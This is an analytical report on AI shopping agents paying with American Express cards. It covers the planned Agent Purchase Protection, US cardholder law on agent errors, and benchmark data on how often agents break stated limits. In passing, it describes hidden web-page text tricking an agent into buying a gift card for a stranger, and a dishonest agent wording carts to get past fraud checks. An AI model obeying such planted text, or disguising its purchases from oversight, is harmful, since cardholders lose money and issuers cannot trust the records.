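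The shop's version of the cart is therefore more useful, but the shop may not want to provide it. Building the connection costs money, and item-level data would show American Express what each customer buys and at what price. But the data would also help a shop prove that it sent exactly what the agent ordered. Musat (2026) reported that American Express also says it will protect shops from chargebacks when the agent is at fault. That could make some shops less interested in supplying carts, unless American Express requires them for the protection.

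In an example Bozian gave in October, a customer asks for white Nike sneakers in size 42 and the agent tries to buy Adidas shoes. American Express can block the transaction, according to Begeek. The merchant limit is enough if the customer allowed only Nike's own shop and the agent goes to Adidas's. In a department store that sells both brands, the merchant is the same and the price may be too, so American Express could block the purchase only if someone told it what was in the cart.

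Even an accurate cart can become outdated, because the agent may change it after American Express issues the token. Suppose American Express sees a cart with one pair of black shoes for $140 and issues a token with the customer's $150 limit. If the agent then adds a $9 pair of socks that the shop suggests, the total is $149 and the charge still goes through.

American Express could prevent this by limiting the token to $140, the total in the cart it saw. But the purchase would then fail whenever a merchant added tax or delivery charges later. Comparing the purchase intent with the final cart when the charge is made would be safer. That would require merchants to send more data than they do now, but American Express has designed the kit so that they can keep their existing payment systems.

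### The undisclosed matching method

Comparing a cart with the purchase intent is useful only if American Express can do it well. On 4 May, VentureBeat reported that the company had said agents' carts could be checked against the original intent, but had not disclosed how the check works. The article called this a "black box" that could hinder trust and make the system harder to audit.

VentureBeat explained that more traditional systems combine deterministic checks with semantic evaluation. American Express probably needs both. A deterministic check, such as whether $140 is less than $150, follows a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same data. Semantic evaluation compares meanings, often with an AI model, and could help decide whether "onyx" counts as black.

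A system that required the exact word "black" would reject the onyx shoes, and Shop A would lose a sale it deserved. A more flexible system might accept the midnight pair, and the Card Member would receive navy shoes. Developers can't easily prepare an agent without knowing which approach American Express takes. It is also unclear what happens when American Express receives no cart. Since sharing one is optional, American Express presumably approves many such purchases on the other evidence, but without checking color or size.

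Card companies have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret. If they published their fraud rules, criminals would adjust their purchases to get past them, and a dishonest agent could learn to describe its carts in ways that do the same. This concern is much weaker for honest mistakes, because knowing that onyx counts as black doesn't help anyone steal a card. American Express could keep its fraud models private and still publish how it treats missing carts, or how often its comparison gives the wrong answer.

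The October framework addressed part of the criticism by setting out what a purchase intent can contain and how its main limits reach the payment stage. According to 林, American Express relies on authorization data and payment controls to handle cases where an agent puts the wrong goods in a cart. 林 doesn't explain how the company compares the goods with the request, and Bozian's example shows only what she expects the system to catch.

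Cart Context may not be ready. American Express still listed the specification as under development in May, and neither 林's October report nor Apetrei's December report mentions its completion. Developers who have signed the confidentiality agreement may know more, but customers and merchants outside the program can't judge the method.

For now, a customer using ChatGPT Wallet can do the comparison herself when she approves the final cart. If she looks at the cart, she has a good chance of noticing if the shoes are navy. Apetrei writes that American Express also runs its own validation and risk checks on these purchases, but doesn't describe how they work.

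## What US law already gives a cardholder when an agent buys the wrong thing

If nobody notices the navy shoes in the cart, the Card Member receives them and a $140 charge on her bill. Agent Purchase Protection isn't in force yet, so she has only the rights that US law gives every credit card holder. Most of these rights come from the Truth in Lending Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and extended to card disputes in the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation Z and publishes official comments on how to read it.

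Three of the protections could matter here, depending on how the $140 charge came about. Suppose it happened in one of these ways:

- A thief takes over her agent and has it order shoes for himself.
- The agent orders black shoes, and the shop ships navy ones.
- The agent orders navy shoes, and the shop ships exactly what it ordered.

### The $50 limit on unauthorized use

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of her card, or the amount obtained before she notified the issuer if that is less. Use is unauthorized when someone else uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

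The thief fits this definition because the official comments include transactions that someone starts through fraud. The Card Member may not owe even the $50. An issuer can't charge her anything for an internet order that a stranger placed using only the details on the card, because those details don't identify the user. American Express might argue that its authentication of agent purchases does identify the user, but it could recover at most $50. The large card networks already waive that amount, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

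An issuer that wants to hold a cardholder liable has to investigate her claim reasonably, for example by checking where the parcel went. It may ask for a police report, but it can't reject her claim just because she doesn't supply one. The issuer also has to prove that the user had authority.

A stranger could trick the agent without taking it over, for example by hiding text on a web page that gets it to buy him a gift card. The comment on fraud seems to cover this too, but an issuer could argue that the purchase was made by an agent the cardholder had authorized. The Consumer Bankers Association raised the question of compromised agents in January but did not answer it.

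The $50 limit doesn't apply if the shop ships navy shoes by mistake, because the cardholder authorized the purchase. It applies to an agent's mistaken order for navy shoes only if the agent had no authority to buy them.

### The billing-error procedure

The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives cardholders a formal way to dispute a charge. Billing errors include unauthorized charges and charges for goods that the cardholder didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The official examples include delivery of different goods, delivery of the wrong quantity and late delivery. If the order was for black shoes and the seller sends a navy pair, that is clearly a billing error.

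Suppose American Express sends her statement on 1 March, and her billing cycles follow the calendar months. The deadlines would be:

1. **30 April:** American Express must have received her written notice, because she has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge.
2. **10 May:** If her notice arrived on 10 April, American Express must acknowledge it within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute.
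3. **30 June:** American Express must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles of receiving the notice, and never later than 90 days.

In the meantime she doesn't have to pay the $140. American Express can't try to collect it or report it as overdue, and it can't close her account because she disputed the charge in good faith. If it rejects her claim, it has to explain why and give her copies of its evidence if she asks. If it misses the final deadline, it generally has to credit her account, and it can't use evidence it finds later to reverse a credit, so it has good reason to collect the cart and the purchase intent quickly.

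A thief's order is also a billing error, because the thief had no authority to use the card. A cardholder who misses the 60-day deadline for disputing a billing error still has the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges, which doesn't depend on the dispute procedure.

These protections are much harder to apply to the agent's own mistake. The shop agreed to send navy shoes and did so. The cardholder could say that she never accepted them, and *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, warns merchants to expect this. A customer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to present it as a problem with acceptance or delivery, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

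The shop has the better argument, though Goodwin may be right about what will happen. In the official example of non-acceptance, a customer refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, but the navy shoes match the order the agent placed. The answer could still vary by state, because Regulation Z leaves the meaning of acceptance to state law.

### Claims against the shop

If a shop won't resolve a dispute, a cardholder can raise her claims against the issuer instead and withhold what she still owes for the purchase. The conditions are strict:

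- She has made a good-faith attempt to settle the dispute with the shop.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address.
- She hasn't finished paying for it.

The distance condition is hard to apply to online purchases because state law determines where they took place. A Card Member in Ohio who buys from a shop in Oregon can't be sure she qualifies. The distance and price conditions apply to purchases from a shop that merely accepts American Express, but not from one the issuer owns.

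People who pay their bills in full may lose this right before they discover a problem, though they can still use the billing-error procedure. But the right also covers poor quality. If she accepts the shoes and a sole comes off three weeks later, that isn't a billing error, but she may have a claim against the shop.

The cardholder also has a claim if the shop sends navy shoes when the agent ordered black. But if the agent ordered navy by mistake, she probably has no claim, because the shop did nothing wrong. Regulation Z lets her raise only the claims that state law gives her against the shop.

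| What happened | $50 limit | Billing-error procedure | Claims against the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used her agent | Applies | Applies | Possible, but adds little |
| The agent ordered black and the shop shipped navy | Doesn't apply | Applies | Apply if she meets the conditions |
| The agent ordered navy and the shop shipped navy | Applies only if the agent lacked authority | Clearly applies only if the agent lacked authority | Probably don't apply |

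### Did the agent have authority to buy navy shoes?

Regulation Z also leaves this question to state law, which has long-standing rules about people who act for others. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) explains that agency law attributes an agent's actions to the principal, the person who delegated the task, when the agent has actual, apparent or implied authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of telling an agent to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for a particular show for up to $400 each. Authority can also be implied, as when someone asks for her regular groceries every Sunday and leaves the agent some discretion over how to get them.

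Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads other people to believe. Suppose a restaurant owner has always let her manager order wine on account, and then privately tells him to stop. If he orders another case, the supplier can still expect payment because nobody told it about the change.

The shopping agent had no actual authority to buy navy shoes, because the Card Member asked for black. But it seems to have had apparent authority, because it presented a working payment token and the shop had no reason to doubt it.

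The result is the same for people under the official comments. A cardholder who gives her card to a relative or coworker is liable for the charges even if that person exceeds her instructions, unless she has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. A mother who lends her son a card for groceries would also have to pay for a video game he buys with it.

Goodwin extends this reasoning to software, writing that apparent authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its instructions. It considers disputes between customers and their banks largely settled in the banks' favor.

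Others are less sure. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* gives the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and buys a more expensive product. The customer may call the charge unauthorized, while the bank and the merchant call it valid. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* tells retailers not to assume that they can enforce every agent's purchase against the consumer. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it "at best, unclear" whether permission for an AI agent to buy things counts as authority under Regulation Z. Its doubts are more persuasive because its members would save money if their customers were always liable.

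One of those doubts is whether software can legally be an "agent." Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent must agree to act for the principal. The association notes that this assumes a person or organization that can understand and carry out duties such as loyalty. Software may therefore not meet the legal definition.

This argument might not help the Card Member. Unauthorized use requires another person to use the card, so a court could decide that she bought the shoes herself with a complicated tool. Or it could treat the company behind the agent as the person she authorized, and then the comment about relatives and coworkers would count against her.

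The ACE kit may give the cardholder a better argument. Apparent authority depends on what others could reasonably believe, and American Express had a purchase intent that specified black. If it also received the cart, it could have seen that the agent was exceeding its instructions. By contrast, an issuer usually doesn't know what a mother told her son. American Express could answer that the shop's belief is what matters, or that recording a limit doesn't withdraw the agent's permission.

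She would also have to show that she got no benefit from the purchase, which would be hard if she wore the shoes. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who was paid $25 a month to let someone else use his account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use, because he had benefited.

Under current law, the issuer would probably win a dispute over the navy shoes, because the comment about people who exceed their authority closely fits this case and the arguments against applying it to software are untested.

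Her position would be weaker still if she had never mentioned the condition the agent failed to meet. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within all the customer's limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use, but to win, she would have to persuade someone that her instructions included this unstated condition.

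### A 1999 law about machines that make contracts

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, and it deals directly with automated purchases. It governs the sale of the shoes and leaves the card payment to other laws, but a court could look to it when deciding whether the agent's order was the Card Member's.

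The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody saw its terms. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. On this view, the Card Member is responsible for the order for navy shoes. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also concludes that shopping agents can probably make binding purchases for their users.

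Treating the agent as a tool could leave the cardholder worse off than if she had hired a person. If a human shopper disobeys her instructions and buys the wrong color, she may have a claim against him. A tool has no authority to exceed, so she would have no similar claim if it made the same mistake.

The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions but expected that AI might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically." They left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They didn't say whether greater autonomy should make the user more or less responsible.

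### The act's rule on errors

The act also has a rule for undoing mistaken orders, which some lawyers have suggested could help people whose agents buy the wrong thing. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says the rule lets a user reverse a transaction if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule similarly and adds that it applies "even if the user made the error."

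The rule covers only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose the Card Member shops without an agent and types 10 pairs of shoes instead of 1, and the shop's automated checkout gives her no chance to correct the number. She can undo the order if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes and hasn't benefited from them. The Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* contains the rule in nearly the same words.

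She might argue that the shopping agent belongs to the AI company and is therefore someone else's electronic agent. The rule might then cover her own mistake, such as requesting the wrong shoe size, if she had no chance to correct it. It still wouldn't cover the navy shoes, because she asked for black and the agent made the mistake. In either case, a confirmation screen would defeat the argument by giving her a chance to catch the problem.

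The official comments leave machine errors mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. Courts sometimes release one side from a contract it made by mistake, especially if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. An order for one pair of navy shoes looks normal, so the seller is unlikely to suspect an error. In an example from the Consumer Bankers Association, an agent orders 500 apples instead of five. A small grocer might have reason to check that order.

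### Claims against the agent's company

A claim against the company behind the agent makes more sense, since its product ignored the word "black." Goodwin considers such disputes unresolved. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The company's terms may disclaim responsibility, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might not enforce a disclaimer that puts the whole burden on users.

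Few people will bring a legal claim over $140. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium on agent payments doubted that many consumers could pursue small claims, because of legal costs and because arbitration clauses often prevent class actions. If the shop accepts returns, sending the shoes back would be much easier.

*When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, an analysis by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, calls the problem "misauthorized commerce" and distinguishes it from fraud. The firm suggests that the parties allocate losses by contract while the law remains unsettled. American Express's promised protection would allocate losses this way for some of its customers.

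### No decision by December 2026

No US court or regulator appears to have decided whether a cardholder must pay when her AI agent exceeds its instructions. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems. In November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents and said Regulation Z's authority test was untested for them.

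The best-known court ruling on shopping agents is about access to a website and doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong item. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's site. According to Patel, in *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, the court found that the agent may have broken federal hacking law even though its users had authorized it, because a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's ban.

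Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, Chargeflow reported. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

Congress has shown more interest. In June, Representative Bill Foster raised the lack of legal certainty about agents' payments, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, urged the House Financial Services Committee to monitor how consumer protection law applies to agents.

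Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the bill would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. These records could help the Card Member prove that she asked for black shoes, but even then she could be liable under the comment on people who exceed their authority.

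Courts have usually adapted old rules to new technology one case at a time, as Professor Hoffman observes in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). That could take years if most disputes are over purchases as small as a pair of shoes. American Express could refund such a purchase without waiting for a ruling, because Regulation Z never requires an issuer to hold a cardholder liable.

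## What Agent Purchase Protection covers and how a claim would be decided

Agent Purchase Protection would commit American Express to refunding mistakes like the navy shoes, but it doesn't appear to be in force as of early December 2026. When 林 checked the company's website on 14 October, the protection was still planned, and American Express hadn't published its full terms or the list of registered agents. Apetrei's December report on ChatGPT Wallet mentions only the protections that already come with each card.

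Some consumer advice has treated the protection as already available. On 12 November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as "currently the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI buys." The company's own wording doesn't support "currently." A Card Member who followed the advice that week would have had only her ordinary dispute rights and her card's existing benefits. The article is more reliable on why people might want the protection. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that "the new refund trap" is that banks hold customers responsible once they have authorized an AI to act.

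American Express's only published description of Agent Purchase Protection is a footnote of nine short points on its web page about the kit. In another footnote, the company classes its plans for customer protections as forward-looking statements, warns readers not to rely on them unduly, and says it has no obligation to update them. The nine points are therefore good evidence of what American Express intends, but a Card Member couldn't yet file a claim under them.

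### The published terms

The protection would apply to US credit cards issued by American Express National Bank or American Express Travel Related Services Company. It would exclude cards that other banks issue on the network, cards issued abroad, and debit cards. The terms don't distinguish personal cards from business ones, and Gebb told This Week in Fintech that the kit's specifications work for both. The protection might be worth more to a business, because Regulation Z's billing-error procedure generally doesn't apply to credit for business purposes.

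The agent must be registered with American Express and connected to the ACE kit. American Express must also receive the authenticated purchase intent from the agent. Read literally, this requirement means a Card Member couldn't replace a missing purchase intent with a screenshot of her chat. She usually wouldn't need to, because the agent can't get a payment token without a Proof of Intent Token. But a registered agent might log in to a shop where she has saved her card and pay with that. American Express would then have no purchase intent for the order, and she might not know it.

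American Express says eligible errors "include" purchases that deviate from the authenticated intent, which leaves room for other kinds of error, but it hasn't named any. A failure to buy probably doesn't count. If the agent misses a cheap fare and the cardholder pays $90 more the next day, the agent's mistake has cost her money, but there is no mistaken charge to refund.

The written terms require the Card Member to start a return with the merchant "where possible" before claiming, but not to complete it. Gebb described a stricter rule to This Week in Fintech, saying that American Express would credit her if the item didn't match her intent and "cannot be returned to the merchant." Under his version, she might have to wait weeks for the shop to inspect the shoes before she could claim. Under either rule, American Express would need a way to avoid refunding money that the shop also refunds.

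The terms cover the full transaction amount and "other reasonable charges directly incurred" because of the error. These terms include no maximum, but the full terms might.

American Express would review and verify each claim. It might refuse claims that are fraudulent or based on a purchase intent that is subjective or impossible to verify, such as one that uses the words "best" or "really nice". American Express gives these grounds only as examples, so the full terms could include others.

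Agent Purchase Protection adds to the ordinary dispute process, and a Card Member could use both. Sometimes she should, because the 60-day deadline for a billing-error notice would keep running while American Express considered a claim for agent error. If she waited for the answer, she could lose her right to dispute the charge as a billing error.

American Express can change the terms at any time, and can suspend or limit purchases by agents. It hasn't said what would happen to permissions that are already open. Suppose a cardholder gives an agent a month to find a cheap flight, and American Express stops covering flights in the second week. If the agent books the wrong date in the third week, the cardholder's claim could depend on whether the old terms still applied.

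American Express hasn't published deadlines for filing or deciding a claim, and it hasn't described any appeal process. It is also unclear whether the Card Member would have to pay the charge while waiting for a decision.

### The questions a claims handler would ask

The terms don't set an order for checking a claim, but it makes sense to start with the questions that are cheapest to answer:

1. **Did she pay with an eligible card?** American Express knows which company issued it.
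2. **Was the agent registered and connected to the kit?** The handler would presumably check its status on the day of the purchase, since American Express might have suspended it later.
3. **Did the agent send a purchase intent that she had authenticated?** The Intent ID should lead to the record.
4. **Does the purchase differ from that record in a way somebody can check?** The handler needs the recorded conditions and reliable details of what the agent ordered.
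5. **Did the agent cause the difference?** If the shop sent the wrong goods, the claim belongs in the ordinary dispute process. If a thief controlled the agent, it is a fraud case.
6. **Has she tried to return the purchase, if she could?** An email from the shop would normally settle this.
7. **How much has she lost?** The handler adds the charge and any reasonable direct costs, then subtracts what the merchant has refunded.
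8. **Is there evidence that the claim is dishonest?** She might, for example, have made the same complaint about every pair of shoes she bought this year.

American Express can answer the first three questions from its own records, probably automatically. Most disagreements will be about the fourth and fifth, where the claim handler may have to rely on information from a shop that never shared the cart or from the agent that made the mistake.

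### Five invented claims

The Card Member confirms a purchase intent for black running shoes in a US women's 9, and the agent orders an 8 for $140. Return postage costs her $12. A size is easy to check and the agent got it wrong, so this is about as clear a claim as the terms allow. Once she has started a return, the amount depends on the shop:

| What the shop does | Shop's refund | Her remaining loss |
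|---|---|---|
| Takes the shoes back and refunds everything she paid | $140 | $12 |
| Takes them back but keeps an $8 delivery charge | $132 | $20 |
| Refuses the return before she posts them | $0 | $140 |

The postage looks like a reasonable charge she incurred directly because of the error, although American Express hasn't given any examples of charges it would accept. It also hasn't said who keeps the shoes if the shop refuses them and American Express refunds the $140. She would have no claim for agent error if the agent had ordered a 9 and the shop had sent an 8, and probably none if the agent had ordered a 9 from a brand whose shoes run small.

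Suppose the agent buys exactly the right shoes and she thinks they are ugly. Gebb told This Week in Fintech that this "wouldn't qualify," and it wouldn't qualify under the written terms either, because the purchase matches the intent. She can return the shoes if the shop allows it. If it doesn't, she might be able to use return protection, an older benefit on some American Express cards that doesn't require her to show that anyone made a mistake. According to The Points Guy, a website about card rewards, it may refund up to $300, excluding shipping, for an item that the seller won't take back within 90 days of purchase.

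The older benefit could also cover the shoes in the wrong size, if the shop refused to take them back and her card included the benefit. For people with these cards, Agent Purchase Protection would add little when an agent buys the wrong inexpensive item, but more when the purchase costs over $300 or can't be shipped back, such as a flight.

In the next case, she confirms a flight on 14 May and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for 15 May, for $420. The wrong date is a clear deviation. She can't return the ticket now, but she might have been able to earlier, because airlines selling tickets in the United States generally have to offer free cancellation for 24 hours, or hold the fare for that long, when the flight is at least a week away. If she noticed the date on the third day, American Express would have to decide whether she had missed her chance. Refusing her claim would be harsh,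 since people use agents to avoid supervising every booking.

The right refund amount is less obvious. Suppose a ticket for 14 May also cost $420 when the agent booked, but now costs $510. If American Express refunds only the first ticket, the agent's mistake has still cost her $90. She could call this a direct cost of the error, while American Express could say that she paid it for a flight she wanted. The airline might also give her a $420 credit for future travel. A full refund from American Express would then leave her with both the money and the credit, unless American Express accounted for the credit. The published terms don't settle either question.

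The fourth Card Member asks for a "really nice" hotel and gets a gloomy one. Her claim would almost certainly fail, because American Express uses those words as an example of what it may not cover. A claim over the "quiet" room in Tearsheet's example would probably fail for the same reason.

The outcome is harder to predict when a request mixes vague and precise conditions. Suppose she asked for a really nice hotel under $250 a night, and the agent booked one at $310. The price is easy to verify, and a fair handler would ignore the words "really nice." But the exclusion applies when the "purchase intent is subjective," which could mean the whole record or only the disputed condition. She would be safer if the agent had suggested "at least four stars" and she had confirmed it. A three-star hotel would then clearly deviate from her request, however nice it was.

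The last customer uses an unregistered agent that runs in her web browser and types her card number into the shop's checkout page. She asks for black shoes in size 9, and it buys red ones in size 12. The error is clear, but the claim fails at the second question. She can rely only on the shop's returns policy, her ordinary dispute rights and any benefits already on her card.

The case is harder if her registered agent hands part of the task to another company's agent that specializes in shoes, and that agent misreads the size. If the registered agent places the order, she can argue that it made the purchase and is responsible for the result, but if the specialist places it, she might lose her cover because of an arrangement she knew nothing about. American Express hasn't said how it would treat purchases that involve more than one agent.

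### When the customer has approved the cart

There may be two records of what the Card Member wanted, although these claims assume that American Express has only one. According to Newsroom America, when a ChatGPT Wallet user approves the final cart with a security check such as Face ID, she also creates a record of the authorized purchase.

Suppose she asked for black shoes and then approved a cart with navy ones. American Express could treat the approval as her latest instruction, in which case the agent bought what she authorized. She could answer that she had asked for black and trusted the agent to follow that request. The terms refer only to "the Card Member-authenticated purchase intent," which might mean either her original request or her approval of the cart.

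American Express would have the better argument if the cart clearly listed the item as "navy," since the approval step is meant to catch such mistakes. The customer's position would be stronger if the cart listed it as "midnight" and showed a tiny photograph. She would have a good claim if the agent changed the cart after she approved it, or ordered the same cart twice.

If approval of the cart counts as the authenticated intent, the protection would cover very little in the only product that uses the kit so far. It could cover more as people give agents more freedom. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits, such as a spending cap, a category of goods or a period of time. Customers would then not see the cart before the agent paid, so they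 would be more likely to need a refund and to qualify for one.

### Telling an error from regret

Gebb would separate the two by comparing the purchase with the shared intent. He told This Week in Fintech that this resembles existing disputes, in which American Express typically sides with a merchant that delivered what the customer expected. He thinks the comparison will get easier as Card Members learn to define what they want, agents get better at summarizing it, and American Express gets better at handling the errors.

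This is a sensible place to start, because a handler can examine a record but not what someone privately wanted. But it will sometimes give odd results. Suppose the shoes cost $150.40 because of a small tax error. A Card Member who loves them won't think about the 40 cents, but one who finds them ugly has a reason to look for a technical deviation and could base a claim on it. The published terms don't require the error to be serious, so a claim that is really about regret could pass. American Express could fix this by ignoring trivial differences or by refunding only the 40 cents.

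The comparison also misses poor work that breaks no condition. Suppose the customer allows either of two shops and any price up to $150, and the agent pays Shop A $149 for shoes that Shop B sells for $115. The purchase matches her intent, but most people would still say the agent had done a bad job. She could protect herself by asking for the cheaper offer, but she may not think of that until she sees the other price. For full protection, she would have to spell out every condition in advance, and she might then prefer to buy the shoes herself.

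Gebb said American Express would take on liability when a third party is involved, provided that the agent is registered and shares the intent. "We're taking on that risk to catalyze the ecosystem," he said, meaning that the company would pay for mistakes now because it wants more people to use agents. According to Kubinec, he also argued that the company is well placed to do this because it already handles customers' disputes.

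His explanation makes the offer more believable at the start, when American Express has most to gain from customers' trust. It is less reassuring about later years, because once people are used to shopping through agents, the company will have less reason to pay for the agents' mistakes. American Express has also reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

### Refunding an overspend or blocking it

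Gebb has said that the payment token blocks a charge over the limit, and he told Tearsheet that the agent "can only act within clearly defined boundaries." But he also told This Week in Fintech that a Card Member whose agent accidentally overspends can ask to be "made whole." He hasn't reconciled these statements, and the written terms don't mention overspending separately. A refund for overspending would presumably follow the same rules as one for any other deviation.

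Those rules fit an overspend badly. Suppose American Express approves $165 for the running shoes, which the Card Member would gladly keep for $150. A $15 refund should make her whole. But the terms require her to start a return first, and then they cover the full transaction amount. She might have to send back shoes she wants to recover $15. Or, if the shop doesn't accept returns, she might get all $165 back and keep the shoes. A rule that lets her keep the goods and claim the excess would avoid both results.

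Blocking a charge over the limit can also hurt the cardholder. If a cardholder sets a limit of $425 for a flight and the fare rises to $430 while the agent is booking, she may lose the seat over $5. By evening the same flight might cost $510, and the protection wouldn't help because the agent never made a purchase. She might want American Express to approve the extra $5 for a flight to a funeral, but not for a pair of shoes.

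American Express could let the cardholder choose what happens when a price exceeds her limit. A purchase intent can already include conditions for further approval, so she could ask for a message on her phone whenever a price is slightly over. American Express has good reason to block charges that are further over the limit. It would know both the limit and the amount, so if it approved such a charge, it could hardly dispute her claim later.

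### What the shop, the developer and the customer still risk

The return requirement would make shops bear part of the cost of agents' mistakes. If Shop A takes back the wrong-size shoes, it loses the sale and has to inspect and restock them, even though it shipped exactly what the agent ordered. American Express's promise to protect shops from chargebacks wouldn't help, because a return is not a chargeback.

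A shop that refuses returns would keep its $140, and American Express would pay the Card Member. The protection would therefore favor shops that refuse returns over those that accept them. If agents make many mistakes, shops could stop accepting returns on agents' purchases and let American Express cover the refunds. American Express could respond by requiring shops to accept returns of agents' mistakes, or by refusing to cover purchases from certain shops, but the published terms include neither measure.

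According to Slashdot, CNBC reported in November that some retailers' sites had added terms disclaiming liability when users' AI-driven purchases go wrong. These terms don't necessarily prevent returns, but they make clear that the retailers don't want to pay for an agent's mistakes.

The developer seems to have the least to lose from an individual claim. Gebb said that American Express was taking on the risk, and the published terms don't require the developer to contribute, though its confidential contract with American Express might. Even without such a clause, the developer would risk losing its registration, and therefore the ability to pay on the network, if its agent made too many mistakes.

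The Card Member bears any losses that a refund doesn't cover. If her shoes arrive on Friday in the wrong size, she may have nothing to wear for Saturday's race. If the agent books her flight for a day too late, she could miss a wedding, and the hotel room she had already booked for it probably wouldn't count as a charge she incurred "directly" because of the error. She also has to notice the mistake, start the return and file the claim, which many people won't do to recover $12 in postage.

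### Could the cover make people careless?

People may take more risk when they don't bear the cost, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers often respond with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. The published terms don't include a deductible, although the trouble of making a claim may have a similar effect.

The terms also encourage a Card Member to read the agent's summary, since she could lose her claim if she doesn't. But the protection gives her more reason to be careless about what she lets the agent buy. A nonrefundable ticket is often cheaper than a flexible one, and she may let the agent choose it if American Express will pay when the agent books the wrong date.

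Some customers will lie. Someone could confirm an intent to buy black shoes, tell the agent in the chat that navy is fine, and then claim that the agent made a mistake. American Express would see a clear deviation from the confirmed intent unless it could get the conversation from the agent's company. It could reduce this risk by accepting only changes that the Card Member has authenticated, and requiring the agent to wait until she has done so. But honest customers would then see another confirmation screen each time they changed their minds.

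Developers' carelessness is the bigger concern, because one developer's decision affects every customer of its agent. A developer might reduce errors by having its agent check the size and color again before paying. The extra check would use computing time and slow the purchase, while much of the benefit would go to American Express, which would pay less in claims. Developers would still have some reason to add the check, since people stop using agents that buy the wrong things, and they would have more reason if they had to pay part of each claim.

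Relying on agents' track records could also reward the wrong behavior. An agent that records only "running shoes" will rarely deviate from what it recorded, however often it buys the wrong size. It would look reliable because it had few proven errors, and its customers would have few valid claims. American Express could count returns and rejected claims as well as successful ones, and require certain details for certain goods. Gebb already expects a budget to be compulsory, and a size and color could be required for shoes.

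## How often agents buy the wrong thing, and what covering it could cost

American Express hasn't published claims data, and Card Members can't file claims until Agent Purchase Protection starts. The best evidence on agents' mistakes comes from experiments where researchers give agents shopping tasks, usually in simulated shops, and count the failures.

An agent can break a limit the customer stated, for example by buying navy shoes when she asked for black. It can also obey every limit and still choose badly, or be deceived by a dishonest seller. Because the protection would cover deviations from the purchase intent, it would clearly apply to the navy shoes, usually not to the bad choice, and only to some deceptions.

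### Breaking a stated limit

Agents almost always obey a price limit when someone else has done the arithmetic. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen AI models on single-item purchases built from real shoppers' reviews, changing one detail at a time. When an item cost 20 percent more than the shopper's limit, the models bought it in 0.4 percent of cases, though some of them bought every comparable item priced below the limit.

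The product information in that test included how the price compared with the limit. In a real shop, the agent may have to work out the total itself, including delivery and discounts. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Eleven models, each run with extended reasoning on and off, were given 291 tasks that involved filling a basket in a simulated shop and choosing among coupons. When the request set a maximum price, only 85 percent of the answers met it.

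Those baskets were much more complicated than an order for one pair of shoes, and the payment token should block most charges over the limit. Mistakes the token can't detect are more likely to lead to claims. In the JD.com test, agents rarely chose the wrong shop, a mistake that a token can usually block. They had more trouble with quantities, and the most trouble choosing products that worked together, such as a phone and a case that fits it.

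The more conditions a request has, the more likely an agent is to miss at least one. Li and colleagues checked about eleven product requirements per task, and agents missed any given requirement roughly 5 to 7 percent of the time. If an agent missed each condition 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 77 percent of requests with five conditions and 60 percent of requests with ten. An agent is therefore more likely to get something wrong with the unicorn party, which has more conditions, than with the shoes, even if its error rate per condition is the same.

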